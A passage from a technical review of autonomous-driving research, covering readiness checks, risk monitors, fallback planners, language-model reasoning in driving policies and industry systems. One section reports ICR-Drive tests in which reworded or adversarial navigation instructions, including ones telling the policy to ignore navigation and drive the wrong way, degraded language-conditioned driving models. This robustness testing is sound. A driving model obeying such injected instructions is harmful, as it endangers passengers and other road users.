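where $D_{\text{rear}}$ and $D_{\text{front}}$ are the distances in metres that the two vehicles need to stop from their speeds $v_{\text{rear}}$ and $v_{\text{front}}$ in metres per second. The numbers assume that the rear driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and then brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at 6. If both vehicles travel at 10 metres per second, the gap must be 13.7 metres. If the rear one travels at 12, it must be 21.0 metres.

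Once the checks pass, the driving model takes over for a trial of up to two seconds. The skill can resume control if the car doesn't move forward and there is no visible reason to wait.

Huang and colleagues compared versions of the system on 62 Bench2Drive routes, with one run each. The driving model AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39 routes. Adding the skills with immediate handover raised this to 55. Adding the readiness checks and the trial raised it to 60 and reduced collisions with other vehicles from four to none. So 16 of the 21 additional successes didn't require the checks or the trial. Four of the other five came from 18 routes that the researchers had added because AutoMoT did badly on them. The researchers removed the checks and the trial together, so either could account for the difference.

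These situations weren't new to the system, because the researchers had developed it on the same benchmark. They also tested an earlier version on Fail2Drive, before adapting it to that benchmark, and it raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82%. This is good evidence that the whole system handles unfamiliar scenes better, but they didn't test the readiness checks separately on Fail2Drive.

### Pausing and resuming a lane change

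A progression signal can be a single number $p$, called a phase variable, that runs from 0 at the start of a manoeuvre to 1 at the end. For a lane change of 3.5 metres that normally takes $T=5$ seconds, let

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{\gamma}{T},\qquad y(p)=3.5\,(10p^3-15p^4+6p^5),$$

where $y$ is the distance moved sideways in metres. A readiness signal sets $\gamma$ to 1 for go, 0 for wait or −1 for go back.

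Suppose a motorcycle appears in the next lane after one second. By then $p$ is 0.2 and the car has moved only 0.2 metres across, so it can wait in its own lane. If the motorcycle takes three seconds to pass, $p$ stays at 0.2 until the car resumes, and the car finishes after eight seconds instead of five. A plan tied to clock time would already put the car 3.3 metres across after four seconds, so a controller following it would suddenly steer hard.

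The same wait would be a bad idea at $p=0.5$, because the car would straddle the lane marking. It should normally either finish or go back. The right readiness decision therefore depends on progress. The car also can't stop moving sideways instantly (at $p=0.2$ its sideways speed is about half a metre per second), so $\gamma$ has to fall gradually.

Dynamic movement primitives, a method from robotics, include a phase variable of this general kind:

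$$\tau\ddot y=\alpha\big(\beta(g-y)-\dot y\big)+f(x),\qquad \tau\dot x=-\alpha_x x.$$

The first term acts like a damped spring that pulls the position $y$ towards a goal $g$. The learned function $f$ shapes the path, and the phase $x$ decays from 1 towards 0 so that this shaping fades out near the goal. The constants $\tau$ and $\alpha_x$ set the pace. To pause a lane change, the controller would have to hold the goal as well as freeze $x$, since the spring would otherwise keep pulling the car across.

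### Movement primitives in a driving policy

Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues, in *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller* (2023), combined movement primitives with a learned behaviour planner, but their final controller has no phase variable. A phase suits a movement with a definite end, such as reaching for a cup, and driving has no such end. They kept only the spring,

$$\ddot y=\alpha\big(\beta(g-y)-\dot y\big),$$

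and let the planner set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at each step. The planner is discrete. It holds probabilities for a few internal states and updates them using features that a network finds in a coloured top-down picture of the scene.

The parameters determine how strongly the spring pulls the car towards its target. If $\beta=\alpha/4$, the spring doesn't overshoot or respond sluggishly. A car one metre from its target and not yet moving towards it then accelerates at 4 m/s² when $\alpha=4$, but at only 1 m/s² when $\alpha=2$. When the car came close to the edge of the road in one left turn, the planner lowered the parameters, which slowed the car slightly and straightened its steering.

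The planner's states could in principle record progress, since each update starts from the previous probabilities. But Li and colleagues started each training example from uniform or random probabilities, so training did not push the planner to learn the order of steps in a manoeuvre.

The study tested the controller on 200 nuScenes scenes in which the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The controller's average deviation from the human driver's path was 5.9, compared with 14.3 for the next best alternative. However, it came close to other vehicles in 16.2% of cases, compared with 11.0% for a plain network that mapped the picture to speed and steering. None of the tests involved deliberately unfamiliar situations, so the results are little evidence of whether progression makes a policy more robust.

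ROSE-Drive keeps a simpler record of progress. In one run, the car borrowed the adjacent lane to pass an obstacle. Once it was past, the vision-language model stopped proposing the manoeuvre, even though the car was still 2.6 metres to the side of its original lane. The system had stored the task as unfinished, so the car still returned to its lane. A progression signal should prevent errors like the model's, but Huang and colleagues give this only as an example and didn't test the system without this memory.

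### Reading an alarm from the policy's own state

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, looked for warnings of failure inside finished policies. Like a linear probe, their monitor is a small readout trained on a network that stays fixed. It uses the features that UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer compute for nearby objects, the map and the car's own plan. The monitor assigns each of the $N$ features a risk value $\ell_n$ and combines these into

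$$g=\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n}\Big).$$

Suppose that 99 features have a value of 0 and one, for a car that is about to cut in, has a value of 8. Their plain average is 0.08, but $g$ is 3.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, $g$ gives a risk score of 0.97, while the plain average would give 0.52, so one dangerous car can raise the score even when there are many harmless objects.

Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise the last two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. They used 132 Bench2Drive routes for training and 44 others for testing. One baseline, temporal consistency, uses changes in the policy's recent plans and commands as its warning sign.

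| Policy | Failures with a warning, temporal consistency | Failures with a warning, SRP | Average warning, temporal consistency | Average warning, SRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50.5% | 49.7% | 0.63 s | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 57.3% | 72.5% | 0.77 s | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 72.3% | 71.3% | 1.16 s | 1.23 s |

A missed failure counts as zero seconds of warning in the averages. For the failures SRP caught, the warning came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, 1.4 seconds is just enough time to stop for a stationary obstacle if the brakes respond within about half a second.

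For this table, the researchers set each threshold on the test routes so that at most 5% of the frames outside the two-second windows caused an alarm. That still allows up to three seconds of false alarm per minute of ordinary driving, which would be intolerable if every alarm triggered the brakes. A real car would also need a threshold chosen in advance. When Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds on separate validation routes, temporal consistency caught 60.1% of DriveTransformer's failures and SRP caught only 43.7%. SRP stayed ahead for the other two policies.

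With the same fixed thresholds, SRP caught 69% to 72% of failures on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 50% to 68% on 20 CARLA leaderboard routes. It can therefore detect failures on new routes, but it wasn't tested on types of hazard deliberately left out of its training.

The features for the car's own plan seem to matter most. When Liang and colleagues retrained the DriveTransformer monitor without them, it caught only 31.0% of failures. Without the features for other road users, it caught 50.6%, about as many as the complete monitor.

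SRP only raised an alarm and did not change how the policy drove. The results show that a policy's internal state often contains signs of an approaching failure, but they do not show that acting on those signs would prevent it.

### Switching to another planner

A risk signal can also trigger a switch from one planner to another. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026), TransFuser++ drives by default. At each point of its planned path, the software adds up the risks from other road users, lane markings, junctions and the edge of the road. If the highest total exceeds 0.7, a second planner takes over and searches for the path with the lowest risk.

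Hand-written rules set the risk values. For example, if an ambulance is expected to reach the junction within ten seconds, the car loses its right of way and the risk of entering the junction rises from 0 to as much as 4. The second planner then stops the car. The check looks up to three seconds ahead, but the policy's path is only about 12.5 metres long, which a car covers in 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h.

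The researchers tested the system in CARLA with 160 variations of a vehicle running a red light.

| System | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with roadside objects |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 48 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ with risk check and second planner | 5 | 7 |
| TFv6, a newer version of the policy, alone | 8 | 0 |

Janssen and colleagues report 89% fewer collisions, counting only collisions with vehicles. When collisions with roadside objects are included, the total fell from 48 to 12, or 75%. The seven new crashes, all into trees or fences, happened at the junction where the other vehicle came from the front. In each, the risk signal triggered a takeover, but the fallback planner then caused the crash by demanding a sharper turn than the car could follow.

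TFv6 had fewer total crashes without any risk check, so a better policy helped at least as much here as the added safety system. TFv6 might also benefit from the check, but the researchers didn't combine them.

Vehicles running red lights may be rare in the policy's training data, but the risk check already covered them. Janssen and colleagues had added two of the check's four groups of rules for this experiment. The check also took other vehicles' true speeds and lanes from the simulator. The system ran slower than real time. Every test contained a dangerous vehicle, so the results don't show how often the check would raise false alarms in ordinary driving.

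### Correcting the policy only where it can recover

An unnecessary intervention can cause a crash that the policy would have avoided. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, try to limit this by estimating two things. $F$ is 1 if the original policy would stay safe indefinitely from the current state, and 0 otherwise. $G$ measures whether a correction could bring the car back to such a state:

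$$G=\begin{cases}\beta^{k} & \text{if the car can get back safely in } k \text{ steps},\\ 0 & \text{if it cannot,}\end{cases}\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, a recovery that takes ten steps gives $G=0.35$, and a slower one gives less. The system starts correcting the policy's planned path when the estimate of $F$ falls below 0.3 and that of $G$ is at least 0.1. It stops when $F$ rises above 0.9. Guan and Li prove that this method is safe for any recoverable disturbance, but the proof assumes exact values of $F$ and $G$ and fully predictable traffic. The system they tested estimates both values with neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

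Guan and Li ran 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded city driving that comes with a simulator. The original policy crashed or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they also retrained the entire policy by reinforcement learning on the same data.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
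| Corrected only when needed | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| Retrained entirely | 111 | 593 | 726 |

The two methods repaired about the same number of failures, but retraining caused far more new ones. The selective method intervened in only 5.8% of the scenarios that were already safe. Guan and Li say it reduced safety incidents by 48%, but the net reduction is 43% after counting the 13 new failures.

More of the remaining failures came from late or wrong corrections than from the signal not triggering one, though the figures separate the two only roughly. The system intervened in 202 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios (83%), and 117 of those ended safely. In the other 85, it intervened too late or made the wrong correction. In the 42 scenarios without an intervention, the signal either failed to detect the danger or classified recovery as impossible.

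Guan and Li also removed individual corrections in one scenario, where a vehicle was pulling out from the side and the system corrected the policy three times, for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 seconds. Removing either of the longer corrections led to a collision. Removing the shortest reduced the smallest gap between the cars from 53 to 45 centimetres. This is direct evidence that the corrections changed the outcome, though only in one case. The car escaped by speeding up on the approach to a red light, so avoiding a collision isn't all that matters.

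### Fear as a guide to training

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a risk signal mainly to decide when a policy needs help during training. Several networks predict the next state and the probability $\hat c$ of a safety violation. The researchers combine this probability with the predictions' uncertainty $\hat\sigma$ into a value they call fear:

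$$\text{fear}=\beta\hat c+(1-\beta)\hat\sigma.$$

An expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, and the policy learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the networks have recently predicted badly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the probability of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.6, which gives a fear of 0.4. On a familiar road, the threshold might be 0.55, so the policy would keep control. On an unfamiliar road, it might be 0.35, so the expert would take over.

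In 100 test scenarios that the researchers made more dangerous, the trained policy collided in 13.2% of cases. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method, collided in 43.8%, and FNI-RL, an earlier method that also uses a fear signal, in 29.0%. In the ordinary versions of these scenarios, the rates were 8.8%, 21.2% and 12.4%. None of these scenarios appeared in training, but the researchers generated them in the same way as the training scenarios. The policies received distances to vehicles and road edges, not camera images.

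The expert played no part in the tests, so fear had improved the policy beforehand rather than triggering a fallback while the car was driving. Much of the benefit may have come from the expert's demonstrations. In trials with a small indoor robot, SAC reached its goal in 47 of 80 runs and the fear-guided method in all 80. HG-DAgger, which learns from expert corrections without the fear signal, reached it in 70. Training with expert help at random moments would be a better comparison, but Hu and colleagues don't report that test.

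*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses fear while the car is driving. The system predicts how nearby vehicles will move and chooses between a policy for ordinary traffic and one for emergency braking. The paper reports a higher success rate than earlier methods. But the system's only information about its surroundings is the distances, directions, speeds and headings of other vehicles, so an object such as a tarpaulin could not trigger fear.

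### Can the signal fail together with the policy?

A learned signal may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the policy, especially if the two share features. Cultrera and colleagues found good evidence of this in 50 drives where their policy still got stuck at traffic lights. They took the part of the image that had most influenced the stop/go stage and searched the training data for similar features. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light, and in another 18% they contained a crossing pedestrian. The network had attended to the right part of the image but misidentified the light, and the stop/go signal could not correct this error because it depended on the same features.

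A system could repair far fewer failures if its risk signal misses more of the danger in unfamiliar situations. Guan and Li's system failed to intervene in 17% of the unsafe scenarios and repaired 48% of failures. If it failed to intervene in 60% of them in unfamiliar situations, it would repair only 23% of failures, even if its corrections worked just as well.

A signal that responds to unfamiliarity should do better, and Hu and colleagues have some evidence that their fear signal responds this way. When they moved a policy to a new route during training, fear and expert takeovers both increased at once, then declined as the policy adapted. But they warn that fear may be wrong in highly atypical scenes or when sensors work badly. Their formula also averages the networks' uncertainty estimates without measuring how much their outputs differ, so fear could stay low if every network's output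 were wrong but had low estimated uncertainty.

None of these studies runs the most direct test of the objection, which would be to withhold a type of hazard from both the policy and the signal and then report how often the signal gives no warning when the policy fails.

A signal can also use evidence the policy lacks. ROSE-Drive gives the camera-only policy SimLingo a separate laser scanner, which records surfaces even when it cannot classify them. ROSE-Drive also distinguishes "unknown" from "clear", so it doesn't treat missing data as permission to go. This could help with a tarpaulin that billows up from the road, but if the tarpaulin lies flat, the scanner may register only road and the check would still pass.

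## Tests of written reasoning and predicted futures as intermediate steps

A warning signal reduces the scene to one number. Two newer intermediate states hold far more information: a written reason for the next manoeuvre, and a prediction of what will happen if the car carries it out. Developers hope both will help in unfamiliar situations. A language model's training data probably include many descriptions of loads falling off lorries, even if the driving recordings include none. A system that predicts a collision can reject a plan even if no expert driver ever faced the same choice.

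### From images to a reason to a path

Vision-language-action models take in images and text and output driving actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also generate a written reason before they plan a path. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an encoder turns recent camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model then generates, one token at a time, a reason that links a decision to its cause, such as moving right because of construction barriers.

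A second network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts from random numbers $a_0$ and refines them in ten steps,

$$a_{t+0.1}=a_t+0.1\,v(a_t,o,r),$$

where $o$ is the sensor data, $r$ is the written reason and $v$ is the change that the network has learned to make. The result is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, which define a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

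*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert draws on the language model's internal activity for the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt, as well as the written reason. It can therefore plan a path without using the reason, much as TransFuser planned paths that did not reflect its own accurate map.

To teach the model to reason, NVIDIA fine-tuned it on 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons. In some earlier datasets, annotators had seen the whole clip, so their reasons could refer to events that had not happened yet. NVIDIA intended its labels to include only causes that were already visible.

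### Driving with and without a written reason

NVIDIA compared three versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same scenes. The first output only a path, the second also output short action labels describing changes in speed and steering, and the third output a full reason and a path. The table shows the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six generated paths over six seconds.

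| Output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Action labels and path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Written reason and path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

The written reason helped more in difficult scenes, but the short action labels alone achieved about half of the improvement there, so much of the benefit may come from choosing a manoeuvre before working out the details. The measure is also lenient, because a real car has to pick one of the six paths without knowing which is closest.

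The closed-loop evidence is weaker. NVIDIA ran 75 difficult scenarios in AlpaSim, with other road users following their recorded paths. The car left the road in 17% of scenarios without reasoning and in 11% with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scenario, and the uncertainty is two to three percentage points. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 kilometres).

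The model with reasoning had also learned from additional labels, so these results do not show whether it needs to generate the text while driving. *STEER* (2026) tests this more directly. Its model begins each answer with a token that selects either a written reason followed by a path, or a path alone. The researchers could force either option in the same trained model.

| Mode | NAVSIM v1 score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Delay | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
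|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 89.9 | 97.6 | 89.0 | 2.4 s | 67 m |
| Always reason | 90.8 | 97.5 | 90.3 | 6.7 s | 186 m |
| Model chooses | 91.2 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 5.1 s | 142 m |

Reasoning raised the score by 0.9 points, mainly through better progress and fewer departures from the road. It did not reduce collisions. Letting the model choose whether to reason worked slightly better than having it reason every time.

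To teach the model when to reason, the researchers generated answers with and without reasoning for the same scene and compared their scores. Training made the model more likely to reason when an answer with reasoning scored above the average answer without it, and less likely when it scored below. After training, the model picked the better mode in 81% of scenes, but these were ordinary NAVSIM scenes. A model that has never encountered a falling load may also misjudge whether such a scene calls for reasoning.

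### The time it takes to write a reason

Even the fastest of these modes would respond too late to avoid the tarpaulin, as would the BLIP-2 policy. Part of the delay comes from STEER's design, since it also writes the path as text.

Alpamayo avoids this by using a separate action expert. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which the car would cover less than 3 metres. The delay depends heavily on the hardware and software. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports about 250 milliseconds on a desktop computer just for preparing the inputs. Generating text accounts for 78.5% of the model's computing time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

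The latency study cut the total delay by up to 69%, partly by having the model write one reason for all of its alternative paths, where the original software writes a separate reason for each. The paths remained about as varied as before, which suggests that differences between the sampled reasons had little effect on the paths.

### Does the path follow from the reason?

NVIDIA's own results show that better reasons don't automatically lead to better driving. After learning from the labelled reasons, the model still sometimes gave a wrong reason, such as describing normal driving when construction barriers were ahead. In other cases, it gave the right reason but produced the wrong path. At a stop sign, for example, its reason was to stop and then accelerate, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed.

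NVIDIA then trained the model further by reinforcement learning with different rewards. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 against the labels. A set of rules checked whether each path matched its reason in both speed and direction.

| Rewards | Grade for reasons | Path matches reason | Distance from recorded path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
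| Good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and matching paths | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, matching paths and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the written reasons made them more convincing but less consistent with the path. Penalising unsafe paths directly produced the largest drop in close encounters.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the reason caused the path, because both could depend on the same image features. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore edited the reason and left the images unchanged. They changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example, and let the model plan again. Since any rewording might alter the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

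$$\Delta=D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},a_{\text{original}}),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between two paths. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when the camera images were blank.

| Model | Changed decision | Deleted reason | Blank images | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
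| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |

Alpamayo-1.5, released in 2026, was trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the released R1 model. Changing the decision in its written reasoning altered its path, but only a fifth as much as replacing the input images with blank ones. Deleting the reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA's path depended more on whether any text was present than on the decision in the text.

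It is partly desirable for the planner to respond weakly to false text. If the written reason wrongly describes the road as clear, the planner should still use the images that show a tarpaulin. But a reason with so little influence cannot do much to correct a bad plan, and engineers should be wary of treating it as an explanation after a crash.

The last column may understate how often Alpamayo's paths matched its stated reasons. Both Alpamayo models matched slightly less often than choosing a side at random would, which is about half the time. However, Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended. A car that moves left around a parked lorry, as its reason described, may still end up on the "wrong" side if it then returns to its lane or if the road bends right.

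They also edited the images to remove the object named in the reason. Encouragingly, the new reason never implied that the object was still present, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new reason.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Removing the written reasoning from the training data hardly changed the planning scores, but removing the car's own motion and navigation data lowered them greatly. A model that reasons in writing can evidently rely on the same shortcuts as Ego-MLP, the planner without cameras.

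### Decisions from a short list

Senna-2 uses a much simpler intermediate state. Its language model chooses one of four speed actions (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed or stop) and one of five directions. A separate planner receives both choices, along with some of the language model's internal features. The planner also has its own camera features, so it can deviate from those choices.

*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested its system on 256 reconstructed clips of high-risk driving. Agreement in the table is an F1 score, which would be 1 if the path always matched the decision.

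| Version | Clips with an at-fault collision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 28.8% | – |
| With the decision only | 14.8% | 0.660 |
| With the internal features only | 15.1% | 0.688 |
| With both | 14.4% | 0.701 |
| After alignment on recordings | 11.8% | 0.764 |
| After further training in simulation | 7.7% | 0.760 |

The decision alone nearly halved at-fault collisions, and adding the internal features reduced them almost no further. A choice from a short list can therefore give the planner most of the language model's benefit. However, only the versions with a decision or features used the three-billion-parameter language model, so its size and pretraining may explain part of the gain.

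To align the two parts on recordings, Song and colleagues converted each planned path $\tau$ into the decision it implied. They then trained only on examples where this differed from the language model's decision $d$:

$$L=\big(1-C(\tau,d)\big)\,(L_{\text{planner}}+\gamma L_{\text{language}}),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. If the language model chose "keep speed" and the planner drove straight over the tarpaulin, $C$ would be 1 and this stage of training would correct neither. Agreement is useful only if the decision is right.

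The final stage addresses this by penalising paths that come too close to a collision in simulation. It cut at-fault collisions by a third while agreement stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from better driving rather than closer agreement. The 256 test clips came from the same collection as the training clips, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar hazards. The language model also cannot yet run ten times a second on a car's computer, so it runs separately from the planner. Between its runs, the planner uses stored features, which may be out of date when something falls onto the road.

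### Rewording the instructions

Distribution shift can also come from language. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) kept the CARLA route, weather and traffic the same and changed only the wording of the navigation instructions, for instance from "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" to "Just up ahead, take a left."

On short routes, such paraphrases lowered the driving score from 70.4 to 55.5 for the policy LMDrive and from 70.2 to 61.2 for BEVDriver. Instructions to ignore the navigation and go the wrong way lowered both scores to about 37. Most of the loss came from unfinished routes.

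On the full set of routes, however, paraphrasing raised LMDrive's score from 35.6 to 40.8. Misspellings and similar errors raised it by 9.4 points when they came from templates and lowered it by 5.0 when another language model wrote them. There is no sensible reason for spelling mistakes to improve driving, so these changes probably reflect unstable behaviour more than the quality of the instructions.

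These policies received their text from outside, whereas Alpamayo generates its own, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about written reasoning. It still suggests a risk for policies that depend strongly on text, which could drive differently when the same reason is worded differently.

### Scoring actions by their predicted consequences

A world model predicts how the scene will change if the car takes a given action. A planner generates several candidate actions, uses the model to predict the consequences of each, scores them and chooses the best.

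CoPhy, which Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, makes these predictions in a top-down view. Its encoder turns camera and laser data into a description $B_0$ of the surroundings. For each candidate path, the world model then calculates

$$(B_k,e_k)=\mathrm{WM}(B_{k-1},e_{k-1},C),$$

where $e_k$ describes the car's own state after $k$ steps and $C$ contains general information about the scene, such as traffic signs. Another network can turn each $B_k$ into a map with labelled areas for the road and obstacles. During reinforcement learning, software checks these maps for collisions and departures from the road, and rewards the policy accordingly.

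Suppose the car behind the lorry is travelling at 100 km/h and has two candidate plans: carry on for 111 metres over the next four seconds, or brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop after 48 metres. The scores in the table are calculated with CoPhy's formulas for collisions, distance to obstacles and progress, added with equal weights. The calculation leaves out comfort and assumes nothing else is nearby.

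| Predicted map | Action | No collision | Distance | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin marked as an obstacle | carry on | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Tarpaulin marked as an obstacle | brake | 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 2.10 |
| Clear road | carry on | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Clear road | brake | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If the map includes the tarpaulin, braking rates far better than carrying on. If it doesn't, carrying on rates better, however accurately the world model predicts everything else. A fixed interface is therefore still a problem when the system predicts the future, because the system can only consider what the predicted map can represent.

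While driving, CoPhy first discards candidate paths that fit the general scene information poorly, then ranks the rest with a learned score, not with these collision checks. This score uses the predicted futures as input, but CoPhy's developers trained it to favour paths close to the human driver's. It may therefore be unreliable in a situation that no driver in the recordings encountered, even if the prediction is right.

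### Errors where data are scarce

*SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that searches for actions with a world model at every control step and includes a penalty for risk. It also provides a way to analyse the objection that world models fail where they are most needed. Let $J^*(a)$ be the true value of an action and $J(a)$ the world model's estimate. Even if the estimate is right on average for every candidate, the planner picks the candidate $\hat a$ with the highest estimate, and so

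$$\mathbb{E}[J(\hat a)]\;\ge\;\max_a J^*(a)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[J^*(\hat a)].$$

On average, the chosen action is no better than the model estimated, and often worse, because the search tends to select actions that the model has overestimated.

This matters most when some candidates lead into unfamiliar situations. Suppose ten familiar candidates have a true value of 0.9 and ten unfamiliar ones have a true value of 0.5. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the familiar candidates and 0.5 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will average 0.98 among the familiar candidates and 1.27 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar candidate, although all of them are much worse.

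Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate would lower these averages to 0.93 and 0.77, and the planner would usually choose a familiar action. But the penalty depends on an estimate of the system's uncertainty, which, as with the fear signal, may be low in the situations where the prediction is wrong. The penalty also cannot help much if every option is unfamiliar, as both braking and swerving might be behind the lorry.

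Predictions also cover only a short period. *SAFER*'s planner predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 44 metres. The tarpaulin is 60 metres away, so the predicted future would end before the collision. A learned estimate covers what happens after that, but it may have the same gaps as the rest of the system.

### Prediction only during training

ReDrive avoids wrong predictions on the road by making none. During training, one branch of its network plans a path, and another predicts the visual features of later frames, given the path that the human driver took. Both branches share an encoder, which learns from the combined objective

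$$L=L_{\text{plan}}+\lambda L_{\text{future}}.$$

The developers remove the second branch after training. The car then plans directly from its camera images and motion data, which avoids the delay of predicting a future. But it also means the car cannot reject a plan because of the plan's predicted consequences.

In Zhu, Chen and colleagues' (2026) *ReDrive*, adding future prediction raised the NAVSIM v1 score from 89.2 to 89.9. A final training stage used the frozen predictor to compare the expected result of the planner's own path with what happened in the recording. This raised the score to 90.2, and using more frames in pretraining raised it to 91.0.

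On the hard split of NAVSIM v2, ReDrive scored 34.4, compared with 32.2 for Metis, another planner that learns to predict future scenes. Almost all of the difference came from the first stage, where ReDrive scored 82.3 and Metis 75.8. In the second stage, which starts from positions that the human driver never reached, the scores were 42.3 and 41.7. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of adding future prediction only on NAVSIM v1, so it is unclear whether prediction helped in the second-stage positions.

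### Larger models and more pretraining

Systems with reasoning or prediction may do better because they are larger or were trained on more data, rather than because of these intermediate steps. On NAVSIM v1, other changes certainly had a larger effect than the steps did.

| System | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEER | written reason added while driving | 89.9 | 90.8 |
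| STEER, without a written reason | reinforcement learning added | 85.3 | 89.9 |
| ReDrive | future prediction added in training | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| ReDrive | video encoder in place of a DINOv2 image encoder | 84.4 | 89.9 |

The complete systems also score almost the same, with 91.2 for STEER, 91.4 for CoPhy and 91.0 for ReDrive. One writes reasons while driving, one predicts futures and one does neither, so neither intermediate step is necessary for a high score, at least in ordinary driving.

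Alpamayo's results are more favourable to reasoning. In general tests, enlarging the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced its error by 11%, and using 20 times as much data reduced it by 14%. Both reductions are larger than the 5% from adding written reasons in ordinary scenes. But when NVIDIA fine-tuned models of two sizes with and without reasons, size alone made no difference.

| Output, without route information | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
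|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.971 m | 0.976 m |
| Written reason and path | 0.955 m | 0.908 m |

The larger model did better only when it also learned to generate a reason or action labels, so size alone cannot explain the improvement. But these were open-loop tests on ordinary scenes, and Alpamayo still crashed often in *OpenLongTail*'s rare events even though it generated written reasons.

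## Evidence from cars on public roads

Cars on public roads encounter hazards that no benchmark designer chose, so road driving is the most realistic test of a system. But companies disclose much less about their systems than researchers do, and few of them now build anything purely end-to-end or purely modular.

### What the companies have built

Tesla probably comes closest to driving with a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla argues that a camera-only system trained on enough real driving can match one that also has laser scanners, at a fraction of the cost. In privately owned cars, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

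The screen in a Tesla also shows nearby road users, so the software must compute some description of the scene. Outsiders don't know whether the planned path depends on that description.

The London company Wayve also uses end-to-end learning, but designs its system to work with many combinations of sensors. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) says the system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car, which would count as a structured intermediate state, and identifies safe paths. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's head of AI, argues that hand-written safety rules become brittle in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Wayve expects to expand quickly because it doesn't have to map each city first. Nissan plans to use the system in a van, but its technology chief says it is hard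 to see how the system makes decisions.

Waymo gives the most detailed case for additional structure in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The cars it describes use cameras, laser scanners, radar and detailed maps. The company has merged many small, specialised models into a few large ones because the separate modules had become too hard to maintain. But it keeps a separate validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. Waymo objects to pure end-to-end networks because engineers cannot easily find out how these networks reach a decision.

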